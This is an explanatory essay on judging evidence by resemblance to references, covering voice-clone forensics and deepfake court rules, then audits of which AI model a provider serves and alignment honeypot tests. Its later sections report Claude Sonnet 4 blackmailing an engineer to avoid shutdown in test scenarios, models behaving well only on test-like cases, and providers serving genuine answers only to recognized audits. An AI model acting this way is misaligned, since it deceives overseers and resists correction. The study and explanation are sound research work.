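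Detectors are still improving. Xu (2026), in *What Survives the Codec Shift*, studied fakes made with neural codecs, which compress speech into a sequence of codes and rebuild the sound from them. Xu added measurements of the faint residue left after software removes the voice. On codecs absent from the training data, this cut the equal error rate by 60.9% compared with the best existing system that Xu retrained. But a large relative improvement can still leave too many errors for a court, and a telephone line might alter the residue. Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR Challenge 2026*, tested entries from 22 teams on more than 100,000 recordings in several languages, with compression, noise and echo, and concluded that reliable detection under these conditions remained difficult.

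### Is a detector the next score to optimize?

A detector also produces a score, so a developer who can reward a model for similarity to a sample can also reward it for passing the detector. Berisha and colleagues expect attackers to use public detectors and benchmarks to remove the clues that detectors rely on.

Researchers already rank cloning programs by how well they evade detection. *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, 2025) describes a competition that brings together people who generate speech and people who detect spoofs. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Yet Challenging to Detect*, report that their cloning model was the hardest entry to detect for all three spoofing-aware systems used for judging, with a-DCF scores of 0.16, 0.26 and 0.52. A higher score means the systems made more errors, weighted by seriousness, so it counts as success for the cloning model. The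 competition can improve defenses by supplying harder tests, but it also gives developers of cloning programs a reason to try to fool detectors.

The spread of those scores suggests that a clone may do well against one system and less well against another, though some of the difference may come from the systems' errors on human speech. One of the adversarial attacks in ASVspoof 5, a filter called Malafide designed to fool detectors, substantially raised the typical error of detectors without pretrained models, but the best detector in that group did better on two of the altered attacks than on the originals. For detectors with pretrained models, adversarial attacks were still harder to detect on average than ordinary clones, but by a much smaller margin.

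Adding a detector makes the forger's task harder, because the clone has to sound like the tenant and also pass as human speech. Changes that help with one goal may hurt the other. The forger also can't change the voicemail once it is on the landlord's phone. The forger can tune the clone only against detectors that exist when the call is made, but an examiner can test the recording a year later with a detector trained on output from the program the forger used.

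This advantage has limits. If the clone's sound has exactly the same distribution as the tenant's genuine speech, the bound from total variation distance implies that no later detector can tell them apart. A telephone line may also have destroyed the relevant clues. HIVE's trouble with background chatter suggests that a forger could sometimes evade detection without optimizing anything, by playing an ordinary clone in a crowded café.

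A detector therefore gives the forger a second test to pass, but the forger can optimize against it in the same way as against a similarity score. Berisha and colleagues recommend using detectors alongside other evidence, such as signed recordings, to flag suspicious recordings for further checks. They advise against relying on detectors alone for high-stakes decisions.

### Comparing a recording with clones of the same person

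A general detector has to learn how human speech differs from machine speech across all speakers. The examiner in the landlord's case only has to distinguish the tenant's genuine speech from clones of it. The examiner could clone the tenant's voice from the plumbing videos and compare the voicemail with both the clones and the genuine samples. This would give the LR against a clone, which the formula for three explanations requires. The comparison can use oddities of the tenant's speech that a general detector would ignore, such as a regional vowel that the cloning program fails to reproduce.

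Yang, Sun and colleagues tested this approach on six American English speakers, three women and three men. Recordings of four speakers came from YouTube interviews, and recordings of the other two came from collections of clean speech. The researchers cloned each voice with two commercial programs, ElevenLabs and Parrot AI, and generated more than 250 sentences per speaker. They measured the formants at the midpoint of each vowel and modeled how the measurements were distributed in the genuine and cloned speech. For each new vowel, the likelihood ratio was its probability under the genuine model divided by its probability under the clone model.

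Voices change over time, so the researchers also compared two sessions of genuine speech from the same person. For the YouTube speakers, the sessions were usually more than three years apart. If a clone were as close to the person as another genuine session, cloned speech should be at least as hard to tell from genuine speech as one genuine session is from the other.

| Measurement | Cllr, genuine against cloned | Cllr, one genuine session against another |
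|---|---|---|
| Formants of the vowel in "foot" | 0.21–0.44 | 0.51–0.71 |
| Formants over all vowels together | 0.66–0.94 | 0.77–0.98 |
| Pitch over the whole recording | 0.86–0.97 | 0.91–0.98 |
| MFCCs | 0.76–0.92 | 0.90–0.95 |

The vowel in "foot" worked best for all six speakers, with equal error rates of 4% to 8% for the YouTube speakers and 11% to 15% for the clean recordings. The next best vowel differed from speaker to speaker and was clearly weaker, with a Cllr between 0.40 and 0.76. Pitch was nearly useless, and averaging the formants over all vowels lost most of the information. The programs apparently copied the overall sound of the voice better than the details of particular vowels, so the broad measurements examiners already use to compare speakers are probably poorly suited to detecting clones.

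The "foot" result needs some caution. The researchers tested many vowels and reported the two best for each speaker, which favors vowels that did well by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain why the same vowel did best six times, but both cloning programs may have reproduced it poorly, and a later version could fix that. Differences in sound quality between the interviews and the clones may also have helped to separate them. The researchers did not test telephone speech and say that the method would need further adjustment and validation before use in court.

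The method also needs far more speech than the landlord has. Yang, Sun and colleagues suggest about ten minutes each of questioned and genuine speech. The police interview would supply the genuine speech, but the voicemail lasts 20 seconds and may contain the vowel in "foot" only once or twice. An examiner would also have to guess which cloning program the forger used. The LR could be badly wrong if the forger used a different program whose clones had different vowels.

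Other researchers try to avoid that guess by modeling only the person's genuine speech. *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a system that divides known recordings into speech sounds, builds a profile of the speaker from them, and compares each sound in the questioned recording with that profile. This could help an examiner find a false sentence in an otherwise genuine message. But a sound that does not match might come from a clone, another person, or the tenant in an unusual mood. To turn the mismatch into an LR against a clone, an examiner would still need to know how often clones produce it.

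In 2025, Le Roux, Cuccovillo and Aichroth described a detector for a named person that combines several models and calibrates its own scores using statistics from the recording, without separate calibration recordings. They report strong results across different cloning programs and datasets. This would help a laboratory that has little data, but an examiner would still have to show that the calibration works for shouted telephone speech before giving the detector's LR to a court.

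### When to report that origin is inconclusive

Malinka and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when a detector's result belongs in a forensic report. The laboratory first checks whether the recording resembles those used to validate the detector in language, channel, compression, background noise, length and, as far as possible, type of cloning program. If it does, the laboratory confirms the detector's performance under those conditions and calibrates its score. Otherwise, it must build its own set of genuine and synthetic recordings that resemble the case and validate the detector on those. If a sentence may have been inserted, the laboratory must test short segments as well as whole recordings. If it cannot obtain representative data, it should report the origin as inconclusive.

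The rule matches the one the 2021 consensus set for speaker comparison, and for the same reason. Nobody knows what a detector's raw score means for a recording unlike those used in the validation, even though the score may look precise. Malinka and colleagues have not tested how well their procedure works in practice.

One objection to this rule is that "inconclusive" may become the usual answer. The examiner rarely knows which program a forger used, and a new one may have appeared since the last validation. A laboratory that followed the rule strictly could be unable to ever report a conclusion about the recordings that cause the most concern.

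The objection is stronger for some results than for others. A laboratory can measure how often a detector flags genuine speech without knowing anything about the forger's program, because it needs only genuine recordings made under conditions like those of the case. The table assumes that this false alarm rate is 1% and shows how the strength of the evidence depends on the share of the unknown program's clones that the detector would catch.

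| Share of clones caught | LR for a machine if the detector flags the recording | LR for a human if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 20 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.0 |

A flag is fairly strong evidence of synthesis even if the detector catches only a fifth of clones, but a pass is almost no evidence of a human speaker unless the detector catches most of them. The laboratory could therefore sometimes report a flag as support for synthesis, with a range of plausible LRs, and treat a pass as inconclusive. To estimate that range, it could train a detector on all but one of the known cloning programs, test it on the one left out, and repeat this with other programs left out, much as ASVspoof keeps the test programs out of the training data. The range would not cover a program that differs from all the known ones in some important way, or a forger who tuned the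 clone against that detector.

Even the detector's false alarm rate would be hard to measure for the landlord's voicemail, because the laboratory would need many genuine recordings of men shouting into telephones. If it could not get them, its finding on origin would be inconclusive whatever the detector showed. The court should not treat an inconclusive finding as evidence that a human spoke.

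## Provenance, live challenges and the rules of court

If an examiner cannot find enough recordings of men shouting into telephones, neither a speaker comparison nor a synthetic-origin test will help the court much in the landlord's case. The court can still ask which phone made the call, where the tenant was at the time and what happened to the voicemail afterwards. The answers don't depend on how the caller sounded, so they remain useful as cloning programs improve.

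### Why some signs are harder to fake

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta analyzed evidence of this kind in *Trust in Signs* (2001). People often have to judge a property they cannot see, such as honesty or identity, so they look for visible signs of it. An impostor who knows what they look for will try to display the same signs. A sign separates genuine people from impostors completely when:

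cost to the genuine party < benefit of being believed < cost to the imitator

For example, a man phones his aunt and asks her for $1,000. Speaking in his own voice costs him nothing. An impostor once needed a talented mimic and plenty of time to practice, which might have cost $5,000, more than the fraud would bring in. Voice cloning services now cost a few dollars a month, so the nephew's voice no longer meets the second half of the condition.

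Many signs only partly distinguish genuine people from impostors, because some impostors can produce them too. If every genuine caller displays a sign and 1% of impostors do, the sign has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 100. If a cheap program lets 80% of impostors display it, the LR falls to 1.25.

In the voicemail case, the landlord is the one who needs to be believed, since she says that the voicemail is real and that the tenant left it. The caller was not trying to prove his identity. If the voicemail was forged, the forger could be the landlord herself or a stranger who wanted to frame the tenant, and evidence that would expose one may be useless against the other.

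### Custody records and device data

A chain of custody is a record of who has held an item and what they did with it. Digital files also carry metadata, such as the time of recording and the type of device. A guide by Craig Ball on EDRM (2026), a website for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, treats metadata as a chain of custody inside the file. Examiners can compute a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Matching hashes from two dates show that the file stayed the same between them, but they don't show what happened to it before the first date.

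Anyone who controls a phone can edit a file's metadata. It is much harder to make the phone's call log, its backups and the telephone company's records match the edit, especially because the company has no stake in the dispute. If the landlord had cloned the tenant's voice and saved the result on her phone, the company would have no record of the call.

A stranger who played a cloned voice over the phone would leave no such gap. The voicemail would be an authentic recording of a real call, with correct metadata and a perfect chain of custody. Investigators would then have to turn to the phone that made the call. To frame the tenant convincingly, the stranger would need to use the tenant's phone, or at least call when the tenant had no alibi.

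Missing records are usually weak evidence of forgery, because messaging apps often strip metadata, people forward copies and delete originals, and telephone companies keep records only for a limited time. FindLaw therefore advises lawyers to keep the original device and the native file (the file as the device first stored it), and to be ready to explain every transfer.

Records of origin helped police investigate a recording at Pikesville High School, near Baltimore. In the recording, which spread in January 2024, the principal, Eric Eiswert, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Many people believed it, and Eiswert received threats. Police linked the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, to the email account that had sent the recording, and forensic analysts found signs of synthetic speech. In 2025 Darien took a plea deal on a charge of disrupting school operations, without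 admitting guilt, and was sentenced to four months in jail. The email records would have linked him to the recording even if the voice clone had been flawless, but they could not by themselves show that the recording was fake.

### Signed recordings

A recorder can also compute a hash of a file when saving it and sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file has not changed since. C2PA, a technical standard backed by several large technology and media companies, specifies how to attach signed information of this kind to images, video and audio.

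A forger could steal the key or tamper with the device before it signs, but it is simpler to play a clone through a loudspeaker next to an untampered recorder, which will sign the result. The signature would be valid because it authenticates the file, not the source of the sound.

Signing devices can also have ordinary software flaws. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image the camera had not captured. The company then revoked the certificates it had issued, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong.

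A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery while few devices sign their recordings. If 1% of genuine recordings and no fakes are signed, then 99% of genuine recordings and all fakes lack a signature. If 95% of genuine recordings were signed, only 5% would lack one, so a missing signature would be much stronger evidence of forgery. Widespread signing would therefore make it harder for forgers to pass off fakes, but also harder for honest people with old phones to have their recordings believed.

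### Watermarks

Watermarking instead marks the fakes. A cloning service adds an inaudible pattern to its output, and a matching detector can find that pattern. The pattern doesn't burden honest customers, but a forger has to avoid or remove it.

A forger can avoid watermarks by using a downloadable program that doesn't add them, and can often remove existing ones. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, tested nine watermarking methods against 22 kinds of distortion and found that none survived them all. O'Reilly and colleagues, in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025), removed leading watermarks from speech without knowing how they worked and with little loss of sound quality. Someone could also run a genuine recording through a watermarking program to make it look synthetic.

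Suppose that 40% of clones come from services that add watermarks and that half of those watermarks survive a telephone call. A detector that covered all the services would then find a watermark in 20% of clones. If it also wrongly found a watermark in 1 of every 10,000 genuine recordings, a detected watermark would have an LR of 2,000 in favor of a machine, before allowing for planted watermarks. Finding no watermark would have an LR of only 1.25 in favor of a human. In practice, no detector covers every service. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told federal rulemakers in October that each company runs its own watermarking system. She expected these systems to improve but never to become completely reliable.

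### Live challenges

The nephew's aunt can protect herself better than the landlord can, because she can ask a question. In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari took a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and wanted help with a confidential deal. The executive asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Vigna could have answered easily, but an impostor would have needed to know about a private conversation, however closely the voice matched.

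A question like this fails if the forger knows the answer, as a relative or close colleague might. Calling back on a number already known to be genuine avoids that problem, unless the forger controls the phone.

Other challenges require no shared knowledge. In *PITCH* (2024), Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues asked 100 people to do tasks that might disrupt voice-cloning programs, such as whispering, and then cloned the recordings. On a difficult set of samples, listeners working alone correctly classified 72.6% as genuine or cloned, software classified 87.7%, and listeners who could see the software's warnings classified 84.5%. These tasks hinder a forger only until cloning programs learn to handle them, while a forger with a better program would still not know which book Vigna recommended.

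A caller who refuses a challenge may be an impostor or just impatient. If nobody issued a challenge, there is no response to interpret. The landlord came home to a finished message, so she cannot use a live challenge to check it.

### Recognizing a voice under Rule 901

US federal courts do not require any of this evidence before they admit a recording. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), the party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. For a voice, the party can meet this standard under Rule 901(b)(5) by calling a witness who has heard the voice in circumstances that connect it with the alleged speaker. The witness need not be an expert and may have first heard the voice after the disputed recording was made.

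Under this rule, the landlord could identify the tenant's voice on the voicemail after speaking with him a few times about the rent. She would be comparing the recording with her memory of his voice, a similarity check with no measured error rate. The judge would only have to decide whether a jury could reasonably find that she was right.

Tang and Groh's listening experiment gives a rough idea of how strong such testimony is. When their listeners answered "same", the LR was about 2.7 against a stranger but only 1.2 against a clone. The landlord knows the tenant's voice, so she might do much better, at least against strangers.

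*Burnley v. Valentin*, a Virginia case, shows how little a court may require for authentication. Burnley said that a recording might be an AI clone of his voice, complained of gaps in the chain of custody, and denied ever having the conversations from which Walburn claimed to know his voice. Berman reports that the court cited the low standard of Rule 901(a) and found that sworn declarations from Walburn and another witness had established the recording's authenticity.

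The rules took effect in 1975, when few people had the skill to imitate a particular person well enough to fool an acquaintance. The law review article abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) argues that the rules still assume people can tell genuine media from synthetic, or at least recognize when they can't.

### The draft rule on deepfakes

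A committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence has studied this problem since 2023. Its reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, does much of the drafting. In *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Capra (2024) warns that a judge could admit a fake under Rule 901's low standard and a jury could then believe it.

Under the committee's working draft of a new Rule 901(c), a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. If the judge admits it, the other side can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

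According to the draft's explanatory note, published in a report by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a witness who knows the voice would not ordinarily be enough at the second step. The landlord's recognition is weak evidence, with an LR of only 1.2. If the tenant's evidence had convinced the judge that there was a 60% chance of a clone and a 40% chance that the tenant made the call, the landlord's recognition would raise that 40% only to about 44%.

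Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, gave three reasons to treat deepfakes differently from older forgeries: they are easy to make, they are hard to detect, and they can have an outsized effect on a jury. Delfino, a law professor who has proposed her own version of the rule, argues that witness testimony, metadata checks and other existing methods may miss AI manipulation (Delfino, 2025).

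Opponents reply that courts have always dealt with forgeries and that offering fabricated evidence is already a crime. They also say there are too few cases to justify a new rule. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January 2026, only 15 had seen a party challenge a recording or image as a deepfake. The Department of Justice fears that the rule would encourage such claims, delay trials and force prosecutors to hire experts routinely.

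The committee also disagreed about how hard the first step would be. Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Department of Justice, asked how anyone could present evidence of fabrication if deepfakes were undetectable. Furman worried that the step might be too easy, since a defendant could simply swear he was not the person in the recording. Capra answered that the judge would have to find such a statement sufficient, and that a bare accusation would not be enough.

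Capra has since proposed a list of facts that could support a claim of fabrication. Brinsa counts eight, including odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing native file, gaps in the chain of custody, audio glitches and contradictory evidence from other sources. By his count, at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the item itself.

The list would help the tenant if the landlord had fabricated the voicemail, but much less if a stranger had played a clone over the telephone, because the metadata, timestamps, native file and chain of custody would all be in order. The tenant would then need a glitch in the sound or independent evidence, such as proof that he was somewhere else without a phone. An innocent tenant who spent the evening alone at home might never get past the first step, and the landlord's recognition of his voice would then be enough to put the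 recording before the jury.

The survey is also weaker evidence against the rule than it looks, because it counts only the fakes that somebody challenged and misses any that went unnoticed. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. Brinsa notes that nobody has established whether the informant used generative AI, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination caught the fake. The case shows that a fabrication can lead to an indictment before anyone exposes it, but not how often this happens.

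### Machine conclusions without an expert

Proposed Rule 707 concerns openly machine-made evidence. If a forensic examiner testifies that software gave the voicemail an LR of 343, existing rules require the examiner to show that the method is reliable. It is less clear whether that requirement applies when a police officer who knows nothing about the software runs it and reads the result to the jury. Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to that result.

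The published version applied to all "machine-generated" evidence, and most commenters thought the term too broad. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. A revised draft covers only artificial intelligence and normally requires an expert to explain how the system produced the result. Under its explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system under conditions similar to those of the case, much as the 2021 consensus on voice comparison recommends.

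The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warns that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A related complaint is that the rule would help parties get AI evidence admitted without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this" in a comment letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

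Jeffrey Bellin, another law professor, thinks the existing rules can handle forgeries, including those made with AI, but agrees that this gap exists. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. No rule squarely forbids such testimony. The case for a rule on machine conclusions therefore seems stronger than the case for Rule 901(c), because it doesn't depend on how many deepfakes reach the courts.

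Neither rule is close to taking effect. In May 2026 the committee postponed both until its autumn meeting to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers. Furman had said that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 2028 even if the committee published it that summer, and the committee did not publish it. The committee heard from the experts on October 15. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* had reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

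### Calling a recording fake

People can also use the existence of deepfakes to deny genuine recordings, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about statements he made in a 2016 interview about Tesla's driver-assistance software. Tesla's lawyers said they could not vouch for the recording because Musk, like many public figures, was a target of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called this argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. Musk gave the interview in front of an audience at a public conference, so a forger would have needed far more than a convincing voice to fake it.

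*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarizes the council's guidance on claims that evidence is fake. The council advises judges not to accept such a claim merely because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without consideration. One example in the guidance is *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

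The Delhi High Court faced a less clear-cut claim in September 2026. Thapliyal (2026), in *AI-Generated Voice Claim*, reports that the court ordered a forensic examination of a telephone recording submitted by BPTP Limited, a real estate company. According to Webindia123's *Delhi HC orders CBIs CFSL to examine disputed audio in BPTP case* (2026), the company said that Nitin Naresh, a defendant in its lawsuit, had tried to extort money from its representative in a call of about 12 minutes. Naresh denied having the conversation and said the recording could be a clone of his voice.

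Justice Tushar Rao Gedela made no finding about the call. He ordered the company's side to hand over the original recording and the device said to have made it, and asked a government laboratory to determine the file's hash and report within four weeks. The hash can reveal later changes to the file but cannot show how the file was made. The device may be more informative, because a real call should have left traces on it. A matching record from the telephone company would be better still, since neither side controls it, and it would contradict Naresh's denial that they spoke. The laboratory would still need to check whether anyone had altered the recording.

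## AI evaluations that compare a system with references it can imitate

A court can order a company to hand over a phone, as the Delhi court did, but people who pay to use an AI model seldom get to inspect the computer that runs it, so they have to judge the model by its answers. One way is a reference comparison, in which they judge an output by its resemblance to samples that people accept as genuine or good, as an examiner does with the landlord's voicemail. Evaluators use reference comparisons to check which model a company is running, whether a model has the values its developers intended, and whether it might have feelings.

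| What the evaluator wants to know | Reference | Measure of resemblance | Who or what optimizes it | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model a provider runs | Answers from a genuine copy | Statistical distance between two sets of answers | A provider who wants to save money | A cheaper model writes some of the answers |
| Whether a model has good values | Conduct its developers approve of | Share of test cases with such conduct | The developers' training | The model learned what to do in cases like the tests |
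| Whether a model is sentient | Behavior of humans and other animals | Markers of sentience, such as avoiding pain | Training on human text | The model learned the behavior from the text |

### Which model is answering?

A large language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word. Some developers, including Meta with its Llama models, publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Other companies can then run the model and charge customers for each request. These companies can cut costs by quantizing the weights (rounding them to fewer digits) or by quietly using a smaller model.

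Comparing single answers would not reveal this, because a model chooses tokens partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers instead. The auditor sends about 25 prompts, several times each, to the provider and to a genuine copy of the model. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token, then calculates:

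discrepancy = average agreement among genuine answers + average agreement among the provider's answers − 2 × average agreement between the two collections

If the provider runs the genuine model, the three averages should be about equal. If each is 6 matching tokens, the discrepancy is 6 + 6 − 12 = 0. If another model is answering, the averages might be 6, 9 and 5, which gives a discrepancy of 6 + 9 − 10 = 5. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the answers between the collections and repeats the calculation. If 10 of 1,000 shuffles give a discrepancy of 5 or more, the result is significant at the 1% level.

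The cosine score for the landlord's voicemail has no equivalent of the first two averages, which let the test detect answers that are individually plausible but too much alike. In one example, the prompt ended partway through a reference to a book of interviews with horror filmmakers. Any one of three answers from the company Perplexity could have come from the genuine model, but all three named the same publisher and the year 1988, while the genuine model's answers varied.

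In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of flagging a real alteration) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. The false alarm rate was 5%, so a flag was typically about 15 times as probable for an altered model as for a genuine one. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services all passed.

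A flag does not prove that a company swapped the model, because quantization, a watermark or a misapplied setting can also change the answers. But some of these changes were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the genuine model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a provider that substitutes a cheaper model could avoid detection, for example by sending it only some requests. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantized version of a large Llama model, the test flagged the mixture only about as often as it flagged the genuine model, so the likelihood ratio of a flag was about 1. On smaller models, the test usually did little better than chance even when every answer came from the quantized version.

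Other checks were no more reliable. A provider can easily defeat the check of asking a model its name by adding a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama. A classifier that had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy in earlier research was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, at telling a model from its quantized version. On MMLU, a standard exam for language models, a large Llama model scored 78.2% and its quantized version scored 77.8%.

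Substituting one language model for another can matter even when the switch is hard to detect, because the substitutes in these tests are imperfect. A perfect substitute would give the customer the same service, unlike a perfect voice clone, which could send the tenant to prison. But two models with similar exam scores may differ on the customer's own work, and a researcher who publishes results about one model needs to know that another didn't produce them.

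### Honest providers also differ

Providers who run the genuine model choose their own settings, such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Other settings discourage repetition or add a standing instruction to every request. These choices change the answers, so an auditor who compares a provider's answers with a single reference may accuse an honest company. The auditor has to allow for the range of honest settings, much as a voice examiner has to allow for how one person's speech varies between recordings.

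*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, found that this allowance can make a test useless. The researchers calibrated two older tests, one adapted from Gao and colleagues' method, to accept a range of honest settings. With 200 requests per audit, neither test ever detected a provider that substituted 10% of its answers.

Their own method relies on a difference between settings and substitutes. A changed setting shifts all of the answers a little, while a substitute model produces particular answers that the claimed model would rarely write. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates the surprisal of each answer, which is high when the model gives the answer's tokens a low probability. Each answer then gets a standardized score:

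z = (surprisal of the answer − surprisal expected from the model) / standard deviation

If the expected surprisal is 40 with a standard deviation of 6, an answer with a surprisal of 61 has a z-score of 3.5. The auditor adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the z-scores for the whole batch average about zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3, and the provider fails if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and ensures that at most 5% of simulated honest audits would fail under any of them.

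The researchers tried the method on 26 services that appeared honest, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. They also mixed in answers from other models. The table gives the method's power for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests like an ordinary user's.

| Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
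| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, run by another company | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its developer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

As with voice clones, the quality of the imitation matters most. The last two rows concern the same older model, so how a company runs the substitute apparently matters a great deal too. When 10% of the answers come from a substitute, an honest provider is about three times as likely to pass as the provider in the third row, but no more likely to pass than the provider in the fourth, so a pass is no evidence against that fourth kind of substitution.

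Both this method and Gao and colleagues' audit of Llama services need a genuine copy of the model. If a model's weights are secret, a customer could compare a provider's answers with those from the developer's own service, or with earlier answers. Comparing with earlier answers would reveal a change but would not establish that the model was genuine to begin with.

### When the provider recognizes the test

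Unlike the forger in the landlord's case, a provider who can tell which requests come from an auditor doesn't need a good imitation. Cai and colleagues describe a provider who uses the genuine model for prompts that look like tests and a cheaper one for everything else. The auditor correctly concludes that the answers it collected are genuine, but learns nothing about the answers customers receive.

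A provider can lower its chance of being caught by recognizing even some of an auditor's requests. Suppose a provider sends a quarter of its requests to the previous version of Qwen. In *API-TAIL*'s test with short answers and fixed settings, an audit of 200 requests would catch this 73% of the time if the provider treated auditors like everyone else. If the provider recognized four out of five audit requests and answered those with the advertised model, only 5% of the auditor's answers would come from the substitute, and the audit would catch it 9% of the time.

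The auditor can respond by making the test look like ordinary use. Sending one prompt ten times or using questions from a published exam looks suspicious. *API-TAIL* needs only one answer per prompt and takes many of its prompts from real conversations. Customers could go further and audit the answers to their own past requests, which the provider had no reason to treat as a test.

Some providers also report the probability that the model gave each token, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest evidence available from software. But these probabilities vary slightly between computers, and a provider can withhold them, or supply correct ones only when it suspects an audit.

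*DiFR* (2025) uses a shared random seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it writes. A test that compares only the distribution of answers will accept any model with a similar distribution. With the seed, an auditor can rerun the claimed model and should get almost the same text, so a substitute would have to make nearly the same choice at every token. If customers could check any answer this way after receiving it, the provider would not know in advance which answers had to be genuine.

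Special hardware can also certify which program and weights produced an answer. Like a telephone company's call record, this is evidence of origin. Cai and colleagues found that using such hardware reduced the number of tokens a computer could produce by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once. The customer has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the provider has to agree to use the hardware.

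### Good answers as evidence of good values

Alignment is the extent to which an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend. Developers often test alignment by putting a model in an invented situation and checking whether they approve of what it does. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a constitution it wrote, which describes how they should behave. If a model then behaves well on a test, it may have acquired the intended values, or it may have learned only what to do in situations like that one. The second explanation doesn't require deceit, just as a student who has memorized the answers to old geometry exams may sincerely believe that he understands geometry.

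*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that help distinguish between these explanations. The test used honeypots, fictional scenarios in which the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate of misbehavior on the test only to 15%. Responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much training text lowered it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

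They then tried very different training text, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The model is not tempted and takes no action of its own. Three million tokens of this advice lowered the honeypot rate as much as about 85 million tokens of honeypots had, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misbehavior on an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice mattered, since the honeypot rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better.

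Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also improved behavior in situations the training did not cover. In one experiment, it lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a later stage of training.

Two of Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had trained on artificial honeypots, almost never used blackmail on the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

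Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The honeypot rate was a useful warning about Claude Sonnet 4 because nobody had yet trained the model to lower it. A rate of 1% after such training is much less reassuring than it would have been before.

### Unfamiliar tests and internal evidence

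The usual reply is that evaluators can vary the tests until only one explanation fits. A likelihood ratio shows how this could work. Suppose one model has learned a general lesson and another has learned only how to handle honeypots. On unfamiliar cases, the second misbehaves 22% of the time, as Claude Sonnet 4 did before the extra training. The other rates in this example are invented.

| Observation | Probability if the lesson is general | Probability if it is narrow | LR for the general lesson |
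|---|---|---|---|
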